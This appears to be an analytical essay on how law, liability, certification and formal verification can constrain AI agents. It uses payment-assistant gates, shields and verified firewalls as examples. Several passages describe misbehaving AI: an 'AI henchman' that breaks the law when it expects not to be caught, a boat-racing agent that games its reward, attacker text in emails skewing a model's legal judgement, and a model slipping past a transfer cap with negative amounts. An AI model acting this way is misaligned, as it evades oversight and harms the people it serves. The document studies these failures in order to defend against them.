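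Liability falls on a firm that cares about money, so the agent's own indifference to punishment matters mainly when the firm cannot control the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a different danger, the "AI henchman", which is loyal to its principal (the person it acts for) and obeys the law only when doing so serves that person. Sanctions deter such an agent from wrongs that victims could easily detect and trace, since those would cost its principal money, but it still commits the ones it expects to get away with.

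### How courts apply open terms

Most legal duties have never had a formal semantics. Negligence law requires "reasonable care" without listing what that involves, and courts work out the details case by case. *Rules versus Standards*, a 1992 article by the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow, compares two ways of writing law. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, fixes the content of the law before people act, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, leaves a court to fix it afterwards. Rules generally take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply, because each driver has to predict what a court would decide and each court has to decide it. Rules are therefore better when the same situation comes up often, and standards are better when cases are rare and varied.

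Suppose a precise rule costs 1 million to work out and saves 1,000 each time someone would otherwise have to apply a standard. The rule pays for itself after 1,000 cases. Assistants that make thousands of similar transfers a day would pass that number quickly, which favours a rule for the transfer cap. Emails that might identify a patient vary much more, so a standard suits them better.

A rule in Kaplow's sense need not be formal. "No more than 500 a day to any recipient" is a rule, even though a court can wait to decide what counts as one recipient until someone disputes it.

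Waiting helps most when harm comes about in a way that nobody expected. But negligence law generally covers only foreseeable harm, so a developer can argue in its defence that the chain of events was too strange to foresee. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, rejects that defence because developers chose accuracy and efficiency over predictability. It proposes that US courts make it easier for people injured by an agent to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, while still examining the facts closely when deciding whether the developer breached that duty and caused the injury. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that existing doctrine already goes some way towards this, because only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. If agents are known to make unauthorised payments, a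 deployer could not escape liability by showing that nobody had predicted a particular one.

A gate has no equivalent of this reasoning because it can test only for conditions that somebody specified before the action. The court's flexibility has drawbacks, however. Omohundro notes that lawsuits can take years and that untrained jurors' decisions can be hard to predict, so a firm may not know how much care will prove to be enough.

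### Liability against the cost of a gate

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, a 1984 article by Steven Shavell, argues that courts do not have to know which precautions are best if liability leaves that decision to someone who does. When firms know more than regulators about the risks of their activities, making them pay for harm leads them to use that knowledge in choosing precautions. Regulation works better when firms could not pay for the harm they cause or would often escape being sued.

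*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) gives some support for applying this to AI, since most knowledge about how advanced models are built and behave is inside private companies. Hadfield also stresses that no science yet predicts what these models will do. A developer may therefore know more than any regulator but still too little to choose well.

An example shows when liability is enough to make a firm install a gate. A firm runs payment assistants for many customers. Without a gate, the firm has a 2 per cent chance each year of a failure that costs outsiders 10 million. A gate costs 100,000 a year and cuts that chance to 0.2 per cent. Expected harm falls from 200,000 to 20,000 a year, so the gate is worth having because it prevents 180,000 of harm, which is more than it costs.

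Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. If it can pay in full and victims can always trace the harm to it, its expected cost is 200,000 without the gate. With the gate, it is 100,000 for the gate plus 20,000 in damages. The firm installs the gate, and no legislator has had to specify what the gate should check. The result changes when the firm has few assets or may escape detection:

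| Firm's position | Yearly cost without gate | Yearly cost with gate | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, always traced | 200,000 | 120,000 | gate |
| Assets of 3 million, always traced | 60,000 | 106,000 | no gate |
| Can pay in full, traced 40% of the time | 80,000 | 108,000 | no gate |
| Assets of 8 million, traced 60% of the time | 96,000 | 109,600 | no gate |

For the gate to be worth its cost, a firm that is always traced needs assets of about 5.6 million, and a firm that can pay in full needs about a 56 per cent chance of being traced. The firm in the last row passes both thresholds but still does better without the gate, because its limited assets and the chance of escaping detection combine to reduce its expected liability. Limited assets also make a firm indifferent to the scale of a disaster, since a firm with 3 million to lose faces the same maximum loss whether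 the harm is 10 million or 10 billion.

Under negligence, the firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Blycha and colleagues describe the test as weighing the burden of an available precaution against the seriousness of the harm. On the figures above, a court should find that leaving out the gate was negligent. A firm with the gate then owes nothing for the failures that remain, which lowers the thresholds to 5 million in assets or a 50 per cent chance of being traced. This assumes the court estimates the probabilities correctly, which would be difficult for a new kind of system.

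Compulsory insurance can solve the problem of limited assets. An insurer that covers the full 10 million and can verify the gate would charge about 20,000 a year with it and 200,000 without it, so the gate pays for itself in lower premiums. Insurance does not solve the tracing problem, because if victims trace only 40 per cent of failures, the gate reduces the insurer's expected payments by 72,000, which is less than the gate costs. A court could make up for this by multiplying damages by two and a half, to 25 million, but only if the firm or its insurer can pay that much.

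A regulator can also fine a firm for not having a gate, before any harm occurs. For the firm with 3 million, the gate costs 100,000 and saves 54,000 in expected damages, so an expected fine of just over 46,000 is enough to make the gate worthwhile. If inspectors visit one year in ten, the fine has to exceed 460,000, which the firm can afford. The statute can describe the gate in ordinary English, but inspectors must be able to tell whether the firm has one and whether it works.

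### Gaps in legal contracts and in formal rules

Advocates of formal rules can point to the gaps and ambiguities in legal contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) shows that instructions to AI systems have similar gaps for similar reasons. Economists define a complete contingent contract as an enforceable agreement that sets the reward for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract is routinely impossible to write because the parties cannot foresee everything, covering rare events costs too much, and courts cannot verify some facts. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge fill it once more is known. An order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars looks complete, but the parties probably do not mean it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or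 payment for rotten peas.

Designers of AI systems face the same difficulty when they write a reward function, the numerical score that a system learns to maximise. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The system learned to collect points by circling through the targets and never finished the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward does not cover vases. A human worker paid by the box walks around the vase, even though her agreement does not cover vases either. She knows that she might have to pay for the breakage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Courts and social norms add implied terms to her legal contract, and she can work out roughly what they are.

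This helps the case for law because it explains how an incomplete text can bind someone. But the worker avoids the vase because she anticipates how others would fill the gap. A supplier's managers can also anticipate this, so implied terms can influence how they build the assistant. Those terms influence what the assistant does only if it can reason about them and acts on its conclusions, or if somebody has built them into a gate.

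Formal rules have gaps too, and a gate that enforces them applies a fixed default to any action they do not mention. If the default is to allow, an assistant with a cap on transfers can spend 600 on gift cards through a shopping tool. If the default is to block, the gate also stops harmless purchases. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which proposes formal agreements for agents, gives the example of a travel agreement that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so an unusable trip can satisfy every clause. Proving compliance does not correct a bad rule either. *Proof of Execution* (2026), which describes a way to verify that an agent stayed within its formal permissions, acknowledges that a harmful action will pass verification if those permissions allow it.

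The customer who lost 600 in gift cards can still go to court, where a judge may find that a reasonable supplier would have covered such purchases. No court interprets a formal rule at the moment the system acts. The people affected can sue afterwards unless they have signed away their claims, but they may never recover the money.

Formalising only part of a duty can also worsen compliance with the rest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take this point from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that strong rewards for measurable work can draw effort away from work that is hard to measure. For instance, paying teachers by test results encourages them to teach to the test. If customers judge a supplier only by how often its assistants break the cap, the supplier has less reason to work on preventing emails that reveal too much.

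### Registration, regulatory markets and certification

Several proposals try to fix the weaknesses of liability without formalising everything an agent may do. Hadfield proposes a public register that would link each agent to an accountable person or business, so that people with claims could trace who is responsible. She compares it to company registers, which give a name and address for legal papers so that someone with a claim does not have to find the shareholders. If legislatures ever allow agents to own property and be sued themselves, the register would record the agents' assets instead.

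She also wants developers to register their most advanced models. They would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data they used, what tests they ran and what risks they know of, but they would not have to meet any safety standard. Businesses that bought unregistered models would face penalties, much as employers do when they fail to check that a new worker may legally work in the country.

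Hadfield says the register can serve as an "off-switch" because buyers have to check it. If software looked up a model's registration each time it called the model, suspending the registration would quickly stop the model's use. Such a check is a gate that depends on one stored bit, like the gate for the revocation rule. It would let officials stop a machine without formally specifying what the machine may do. But a suspension would stop harmless transfers along with harmful ones, and officials could impose it only after noticing a reason to. It also wouldn't stop a firm that downloads a model and runs it privately without checking the register. Hadfield leaves open whether the law should require a check in that case.

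Her third proposal, which she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, is a regulatory market. A government sets the outcome it wants, such as an accident rate for autonomous vehicles below that of human drivers. Licensed private regulators compete to turn that outcome into technical requirements, and each developer must choose a regulator and meet its requirements. To keep their licences, regulators must continue to show that their methods achieve the outcome. Elected governments would thus decide how much risk is acceptable and leave the methods to people with more technical knowledge.

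A gate cannot enforce outcomes of this kind. An accident rate is a property of many runs, so no single trace can violate it, but a regulator can count accidents and act on the total. Relying on totals also limits the proposal. Private regulators that depend on developers for business have a reason to be lenient, so the government has to be able to check the results, and there would be hardly any to check for a disaster that might happen once in decades.

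Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary system of private oversight. Private bodies, which a government authorises and supervises, would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability, the duty to compensate people for civil wrongs, when customers misuse their models. Certification would apply to the whole firm because developers change individual models almost weekly. Safeguards could include watching for illicit requests and making models harder to manipulate. The proposal also includes measures to discourage the private bodies from competing to be the most lenient.

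The reward is worth only as much as the liability it removes. Suppose all the harm in the earlier example came from customers' misuse. A firm that could pay in full and was always traced would spend up to 120,000 a year on certification and the safeguards required for it, because for that sum it could install the gate and cover its expected damages without joining. The firm with 3 million in assets would spend no more than 60,000. Ball's scheme would therefore appeal most to rich, visible developers, which suits its focus on the few large firms at the frontier, but it would do little about small or anonymous ones. Victims of misuse would lose a claim against certified developers, so they would depend on the certifiers' standards being good.

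### Agents that follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents themselves should have legal duties, though not necessarily rights. They also propose that in high-stakes settings the law should require developers to design agents to refuse illegal actions, even when their principals order them to act. Their proposal concerns future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer.

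Earlier scholars mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that language models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability, and can look up changes to them. If they are right, a machine can follow a law that nobody has formalised, much as a worker follows an implied term not to break vases when the contract doesn't mention them.

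They support the proposal by comparing agents with people and corporations. An employee has no duty to obey an unlawful order. In the United States, states grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, courts can dissolve corporations that repeatedly break the law, and directors breach their duties if they deliberately cause a corporation to break it. The authors consider the case strongest in government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state from liability. An agent that replaced an official might carry out an unlawful order that the official would have refused. They would therefore require anyone deploying an agent in government to show beforehand that it follows the law.

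Many laws depend on what a person intended or knew, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that these concepts do not apply straightforwardly to AI systems. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that looking at conduct may often be enough. An agent that never made a false or misleading statement to obtain someone's property would comply with a ban on deceptive business practices, whatever one thinks about its mental states. A trace would show the statements, though deciding whether one was misleading would still take judgement. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* adds that conduct that is harmless in people may do damage at the speed and scale of AI. Legislators wrote existing laws with people in mind, so an agent could obey all of them and still cause such damage.

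A disposition to follow the law can prevent particular actions, which liability alone cannot do, but it does not provide the guarantee of an exact gate. The model that judges whether an action is legal also reads incoming emails, so an attacker's text may distort its judgement. This fails Anderson's requirement that the check be tamper-proof. It is also hard to show in advance that an agent will follow the law, because passing tests does not rule out later violations. O'Keefe and colleagues do not expect perfect obedience, and they leave open which laws an agent should follow and how much legal risk it may take. An exact gate is clearly safer for the cap and revocation rules. The disposition is more useful for actions that no rule-writer thought of.

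### Legal clauses that machines execute

Blycha and colleagues propose connecting legal documents directly to the software that checks an AI system's actions. Their design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, includes a register that ties each AI system to an identified person or organisation. Each system also has a "smart legal instrument", a legal document with clauses that software evaluates when the system acts. A clause can refer to the statutes and court decisions that apply at that moment, so the check is meant to change when the law does.

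The design responds to what Blycha and colleagues call the legal attribution gap. Existing protocols can confirm that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave the permission was entitled to do so. A bank's software might accept the payment assistant's credentials even though the employee who set it up had no authority over the account. A gate that the deployer writes alone does not solve this problem, because it controls only what the agent can reach. Blycha and colleagues also warn that strict liability could discourage firms from using agents at all if legislatures impose it on deployers who have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

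Executable clauses are subject to the same limits as gates, since a clause that refers to "reasonable care" still needs a person or a fallible model to apply it. Translation also introduces errors. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates an executable legal contract for an agent, and three of the four machine translations that passed acceptance had silent errors of meaning. Blycha and colleagues count drafting among the limits of their design, and list a formal specification, a threat model and empirical validation among the open questions.

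If the code permits a payment that the English text forbids, somebody has to decide which version binds the parties. The parties can decide this when they sign, for example by agreeing that the English text prevails and that the supplier bears the loss. The supplier then has a reason to find translation errors before the customer does, and a court can apply the agreement without reading the code.

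## Proofs about learned controllers and models of the world

A gate checks an agent's actions one at a time because nobody knows in advance what the agent will propose. A proof about the agent could remove some of that uncertainty by showing, before the agent runs, that no input can make it produce a forbidden output. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a typical neural network does a fixed number of multiplications, additions and comparisons and then stops. An algorithm can therefore always determine whether the network's outputs stay within given limits, although it may take too long to be practical.

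### Checking every input at once

A neural network turns numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into other numbers, such as a score for each possible label. It consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training and adds up the results. In the most common design for verification, the neuron outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, an operation called ReLU.

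A verification problem for a neural network resembles a tool contract, with a region of inputs as the precondition and a condition on outputs as the postcondition. The verifier must either prove that every input in the region gives an output that meets the condition or find a counterexample. Running the network on samples may find a counterexample but cannot show that none exists.

Take a network with two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

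- *h₁* = max(0, *x₁* − *x₂*)
- *h₂* = max(0, *x₂* − *x₁*)

The output is *y* = *h₁* + *h₂*, and the rule is that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

The method that requires the least computation passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer. Since *x₁* − *x₂* lies between −1 and 1, *h₁* and *h₂* each lie between 0 and 1. This shows only that their sum lies between 0 and 2, which does not prove the rule. The true maximum is 1 because the two neurons cannot both be positive for the same input, but the calculation does not account for this because it bounds each neuron separately. Proofs from interval bounds like these are always valid, but the bounds are often too loose to produce one.

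An exact solver splits the problem into cases. If *x₁* is at least *x₂*, then *h₂* is zero and *y* equals *x₁* − *x₂*, which is at most 1. If *x₂* is larger, then *h₁* is zero and *y* is again at most 1. Together the cases prove the rule, but each extra neuron can double the number of cases.

Linear bounds make the split unnecessary here. When a neuron's sum *z* lies between −1 and 1, its output max(0, *z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2. So *h₁* is at most (*x₁* − *x₂* + 1)/2 and *h₂* is at most (*x₂* − *x₁* + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the inputs and gives *y* ≤ 1. Larger networks usually need both techniques. A branch-and-bound verifier computes linear bounds, and where they are too loose, it splits a neuron or an input range in two and computes tighter bounds for each half.

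### From aircraft advice to image classifiers

Exact solvers began to work on networks with a practical purpose in 2017, when Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex. They tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype replaced a table of advice, which took up too much memory, with 45 networks. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. A solver that split on every neuron would have to check 2³⁰⁰ cases, so Reluplex splits only when necessary.

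Katz and colleagues used their Reluplex verifier to prove that the aircraft collision-avoidance networks they tested never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds. They also found inputs for which some networks broke other rules. They showed that verifying such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so in the worst case the time taken by every known exact method can grow exponentially with network size.

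The annual competition for such tools still includes the aircraft networks among its test problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2025, seven tools finished the competition, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150. Each tool ran on one rented machine with at most one graphics processor, and the time limits within a benchmark could total at most six hours. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound.

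The benchmarks also include image classifiers. One in the extended track uses VGG-16, a 2014 design with about 138 million weights, far more than the aircraft networks have. Size alone is a poor predictor of difficulty, because a verifier may succeed on a huge network if only a few pixels can vary and fail on a small one if every input can range widely.

Most of the right answers are not known in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies an input that causes it. A mistaken proof can therefore go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

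Proofs of this kind are a long way from covering language models. The software library behind α,β-CROWN can handle transformers, the type of network used in language models. But the closest to language of the benchmarks that the teams list is safenlp, which uses small networks to classify sentences. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers whose only task was to pick the largest of a few numbers.

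A model that writes text is hard to verify for reasons besides its size. It produces a reply one token at a time, feeding each token back in as input, so a proof about a whole reply has to cover many successive runs of the network. The right input region is also unclear. Small changes to every pixel leave a picture looking the same, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of an email, and a complete rewording can preserve it. NNV, another tool in the competition, has a statistical method that works better on large networks. It uses conformal prediction, the idea behind Ray's thresholds for gates, and like them it gives a probability instead of a proof.

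### What a robustness proof leaves out

A typical competition problem concerns local robustness. It starts with one picture, say of a handwritten 7, in which each pixel may change by up to a small amount *ε*. If the verifier succeeds, it has proved that the network gives every such picture the same label as the original.

This proof does not show that the network does no harm. It covers only pictures that differ from one original by at most *ε*, which excludes larger changes such as rotating the digit or covering half of it. It also doesn't show that the label is correct. A network that labels every road sign "speed limit" is perfectly robust, but it mislabels every stop sign.

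The proofs about ACAS Xu covered whole ranges of encounters, so they are more informative than proofs about single pictures. But they establish only what advice the network gives. Whether the two aircraft miss each other also depends on how fast they turn, what the other aircraft does, and what the network advises a second later. Kaulen and colleagues note that one of the tools, CORA, can also analyse a network as part of a larger system, for instance a network driving a car that must keep a safe distance for some period. That analysis requires a mathematical model of how the car moves.

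### Shielding a system that learns

Engineers who have a model of the environment can restrict a network's actions instead of verifying the network. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed this approach for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. This trial and error can be dangerous outside a simulation, so they put a gate called a shield between the learner and its environment. The shield uses a model of the environment to plan ahead.

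The payment gate could enforce the cap without predicting later states, because it could block the transfer that would exceed it. But a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, because no action can prevent the violation once it is one step away.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed. The tank must not overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The learner tries to save energy without information about how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level.

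The shield's limits come from working backwards. Count in whole litres and treat levels from 1 to 99 as safe. In the worst case, an open valve adds 2 litres a second while nothing flows out:

| Seconds the valve must still stay open | Highest level that is still safe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 |
| 1 | 97 |
| 2 | 95 |
| 3 | 93 |

The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A check covering only the next second would allow opening it at 95, since the level could reach at most 97 in that time, but after three seconds it could be 101. With the valve closed, the tank can lose 1 litre a second, so by the same reasoning the shield forbids closing the valve below 4 litres.

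The general method treats the problem as a game. At each turn the environment can do anything the model allows, and the system responds with an action. A program first removes every state in which the rule is broken. It then removes every state from which the environment can force the game into a removed state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. In each remaining state, the system has at least one action that keeps it within the remaining states, and the shield blocks any action that could take it outside them. The tank's game has 602 states, most of which remain.

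Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, if the environment behaves as the model allows, the resulting shield always has an action to offer and never permits a violation. They also prove that it blocks an action only if there is some environment, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, in which the action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did next.

A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the learner choose freely and replace unsafe choices. Replacement also works on a system that has finished training, but during training the designer must decide what reward to give for the replaced action. Punishing the learner may teach it to avoid the action, but this is not guaranteed. If the learner instead receives the reward that the substitute earned, training does not discourage it from proposing the unsafe action. Either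 way, the operator has to keep the shield on after training.

The original experiments used a robot in a grid world, a simulated car, the water tank and the video game Pac-Man. In simulations like these, engineers can make the model match the environment. A real tank might spring a leak and lose 5 litres a second, and the guarantee would then no longer hold. In the mathematical game, the system wins by definition if an event outside the model occurs, so the guarantee does not cover such events.

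### Shields that allow some risk

Often no action is certain to be safe. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe software for shields that work with probabilities. For an action *a* in state *s*, the software calculates

risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *r*(*s*′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′, *P* is the probability of reaching each one, and *r*(*s*′) is the lowest probability of an eventual violation that any behaviour can achieve from there. The shield allows the action if its risk does not exceed a chosen threshold. If every action exceeds the threshold, it allows only the least risky.

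Suppose an agent walks across slippery tiles near a pool of lava. Each step has a 10 per cent chance of sending it to the lava's edge, where even the best move has a 5 per cent chance of ending in the lava. If the agent could otherwise stay clear of the lava, the risk of a step is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. A risk threshold of 0.01 permits the step, while a threshold of 0.001 makes the agent walk further from the lava.

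Pranger and Könighofer trained agents in a similar grid world, where the chance of slipping was 0.1. Agents gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for slipping into lava. In results averaged over five training runs, agents with shields at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early and had few accidents. The agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it kept having accidents throughout training, so its reward did not show that it had become safe.

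In their second grid world, an opponent tried to catch the agent. The shield was designed for an opponent that always makes the worst possible move for the agent, and its threshold was zero. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture. Both results come from small grids whose models the software generated directly from the definition of the game, so neither experiment tested the shield with a model that differed from the environment.

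The threshold applies to each action separately, and the calculation assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The risk over a whole run can therefore be much higher. An agent that attempts 100 steps in a row at a risk of 0.005 each has about a 39 per cent chance of ending in the lava.

Model size is another limit. Pranger and Könighofer's tool stores every state individually, which restricts it to small models, and they plan to replace this storage method. Ten features with ten possible values each give 10 billion states. Engineers can reduce the number by leaving out features that don't affect safety, as the tank's model leaves out the heater. Nobody has a list of states for an assistant that reads and writes email, or the probabilities of moving between them.

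### A simple controller as backup

The Simplex design pairs a complex controller, which may be too complicated to verify, with a simple one that engineers have verified. The complex controller normally runs the system, and a switch hands control to the simple one before the system leaves the region from which it can recover. Engineers therefore don't have to work out which actions are safe in every state. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the design in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. He gave the Boeing 777 as an example of the idea, since its secondary flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

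For example, suppose a car with a learned controller is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. The backup controller only brakes, slowing the car by 5 metres per second every second, so the car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the switch checks ten times a second and the car can gain at most 3 metres per second every second, the car could travel about 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second before the next check. Stopping from that speed takes 41.2 metres. The switch therefore has to hand over to the backup controller whenever the gap is less than about 43.2 metres.

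Engineers have to verify the brakes, the switch and the sensor that measures the gap, but not the learned controller. However, the backup may brake when steering around the obstacle would also have been safe. A shield that modelled steering would have allowed that manoeuvre.

The design only works if a simple backup exists. The payment assistant has one for its cap, because refusing a transfer never breaks it. A car in moving traffic cannot safely stop acting, so it needs a controller that can bring it to rest somewhere safe. For work such as treating a patient, it is hard to name any backup that is both simple and reliably harmless.

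### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes applying the same pattern to far more capable systems. It argues that AI systems may soon be at least as critical to safety as the infrastructure that already has to meet strict standards. It also argues that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. Steve Omohundro, whose provable contracts rest on a similar idea, is a co-author.

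Their approach has three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. It has to cover every consequence that matters for safety and represent what its builders don't know.
- The safety specification states mathematically which of those effects are acceptable.
- The verifier has to produce a proof, which other people can check, that the AI system meets the specification if the world model is right.

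The water tank example has all of these on a small scale. Its world model describes the flow of water, its specification is a formula in temporal logic, and its verifier is the program that solves the game. On a larger scale, the model might describe an electricity grid, and the proof might show that the probability of a blackout stays below a stated limit.

Proofs on that scale may be very hard to find, so researchers look for certificates that are easier to check than to discover. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of a system. If the number keeps falling until the system reaches its resting point, the system is stable. The energy of a pendulum with friction is roughly such a function. For a complicated system, a neural network can learn a candidate function, and a tool such as α,β-CROWN can then try to prove that the number keeps falling.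 The tool's developers told Kaulen and colleagues that a new technique cut the running time for such problems by more than half.

### Can anyone build the model or write the specification?

Critics doubt that an accurate world model can be built for the most serious threats. In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that these threats involve systems, such as the human body, that are too complex to model and too hard to measure. Proving that a new molecule will not hurt anybody would require an accurate model of human biology, and no such model exists.

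Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, directs a British programme that pursues the idea. The programme's current thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), proposes a common mathematical language in which specialists can write separate models and combine them. It does not claim that one model could cover the world. The language should be able to represent both ordinary chance and cases where nobody can assign a probability. Specialists can then make a model deliberately cautious by having it allow more behaviour than the real system would show. The tank's model, for example, allows any inflow between 1 and 2 litres.

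However, a cautious model can leave the shield with no safe action. If the tank's outflow could be as high as 2 litres a second and the open valve supplied only 1, no strategy could guarantee that water stayed in the tank. A model of people that was cautious enough to be right would have the same problem, because if the reader of an email might do anything at all, almost any email might lead to harm. The reply is therefore persuasive for electricity grids and supply chains, where engineers can give useful limits on what may happen, but weak for a general assistant that talks to people.

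The specification raises a similar problem because "cause no harm", like "personal data", has no agreed mathematical definition. Ammann's thesis aims for narrower statements, such as an upper limit on the probability of a particular bad outcome, relative to what would happen if the AI system did nothing. For a vaccine supply chain, the limit might apply to the chance that a clinic runs out of stock. Limits like this make it possible to write a specification, but it will have gaps, as any formal rule does. For example, a system could meet the limit on shortages while sending clinics more vaccine than they can store. The thesis also calls for research on how affected groups could agree on acceptable risks.

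Even a perfect proof applies only to the model. Suppose a certificate shows that the probability of an accident is at most 0.1 per cent if the model is right, and engineers think there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The overall upper bound on the probability of an accident is then about 5 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from doubt about the model, so a tighter proof would barely reduce it.

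Ammann's answer is to keep checking the model while the system runs. A monitor compares what happens with what the model allows and reports anomalies. She also describes automated systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, which is essentially the Simplex design. In the leaking tank, the monitor would detect within about a second that the level was falling faster than the model allows. This works when errors show up early and the backup can still help, but a harmful drug may show no anomaly until months after patients have taken it.

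The thesis predicts that AI agents will do much of the work of writing models and proofs, and that nobody will have to trust them blindly. A small checking program can catch a false proof, but it cannot establish whether the specification expresses what people wanted. Ammann therefore expects that people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help them inspect both.

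### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Ammann's programme has a budget of £59 million and belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body. Dalrymple set up the programme, and its original thesis came out in early 2024, shortly before the paper on guaranteed safe AI. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper". One part would build the mathematical tools, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would try them out. In April 2025 the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams were to work on quantitative guarantees for the third part.

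ARIA cancelled the training part later that year. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said ordinary commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected. The £18 million set aside for training went to the tools instead.

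The programme's aims also changed. In the thesis, Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. ARIA had worked on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which has since proved false, according to its programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks but let the existing ones finish. In January 2026 Dalrymple told The Guardian that a complete guarantee of reliability might not arrive in time, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026). He considered it more realistic to work on controlling and reducing the damage.

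He has since become the programme's technical adviser. By the autumn of 2026 the main application was cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. One stated goal is to contain AI agents. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of the theoretical work as closed and some as still active, including an Oxford project on the formal certification of agents. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a further call for proposals, with a deadline of 31 October 2026, which offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds verified components. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

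The change of direction moves the programme away from the hardest objections. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall, a program that filters network traffic. Its inputs are strings of bits in published formats, so a proof about it doesn't require a model of human behaviour or biology.

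## Machine-checked proofs about the software around a model

In a machine-checked proof, a program verifies every step of the argument. Language models are too large for today's verifiers, but the program that carries out a model's tool calls can be short and conventional, like the firewall Dalrymple had in mind. Engineers can therefore leave the model unverified and prove properties of this program, which the model's actions must pass through. They assume only that the model's output has the right form, so the proof does not depend on the model.

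The transfer cap of 500 is a simple example. The recorded total, *spent*, starts at 0. If it is at most 500 when a request arrives, it is still at most 500 afterwards, because the gate refuses any transfer that would take it higher. By induction, the total never exceeds 500. This holds regardless of the model's capability or its reason for making a request, even if the model is careless, hijacked by an attacker, or looking for a way round the cap.

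But the proof only covers the recorded total. Suppose the record stands at 500 and the model requests a transfer of −100. The gate allows it and the record falls to 400. If the bank ignores negative transfers, no money comes back, and the model can send another 100. The record then shows 500 while the real total is 600, and the proof is still valid. A precondition that amounts must be positive would prevent this, but only if someone thinks to include it.

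### From proof-carrying code to proof-carrying contracts

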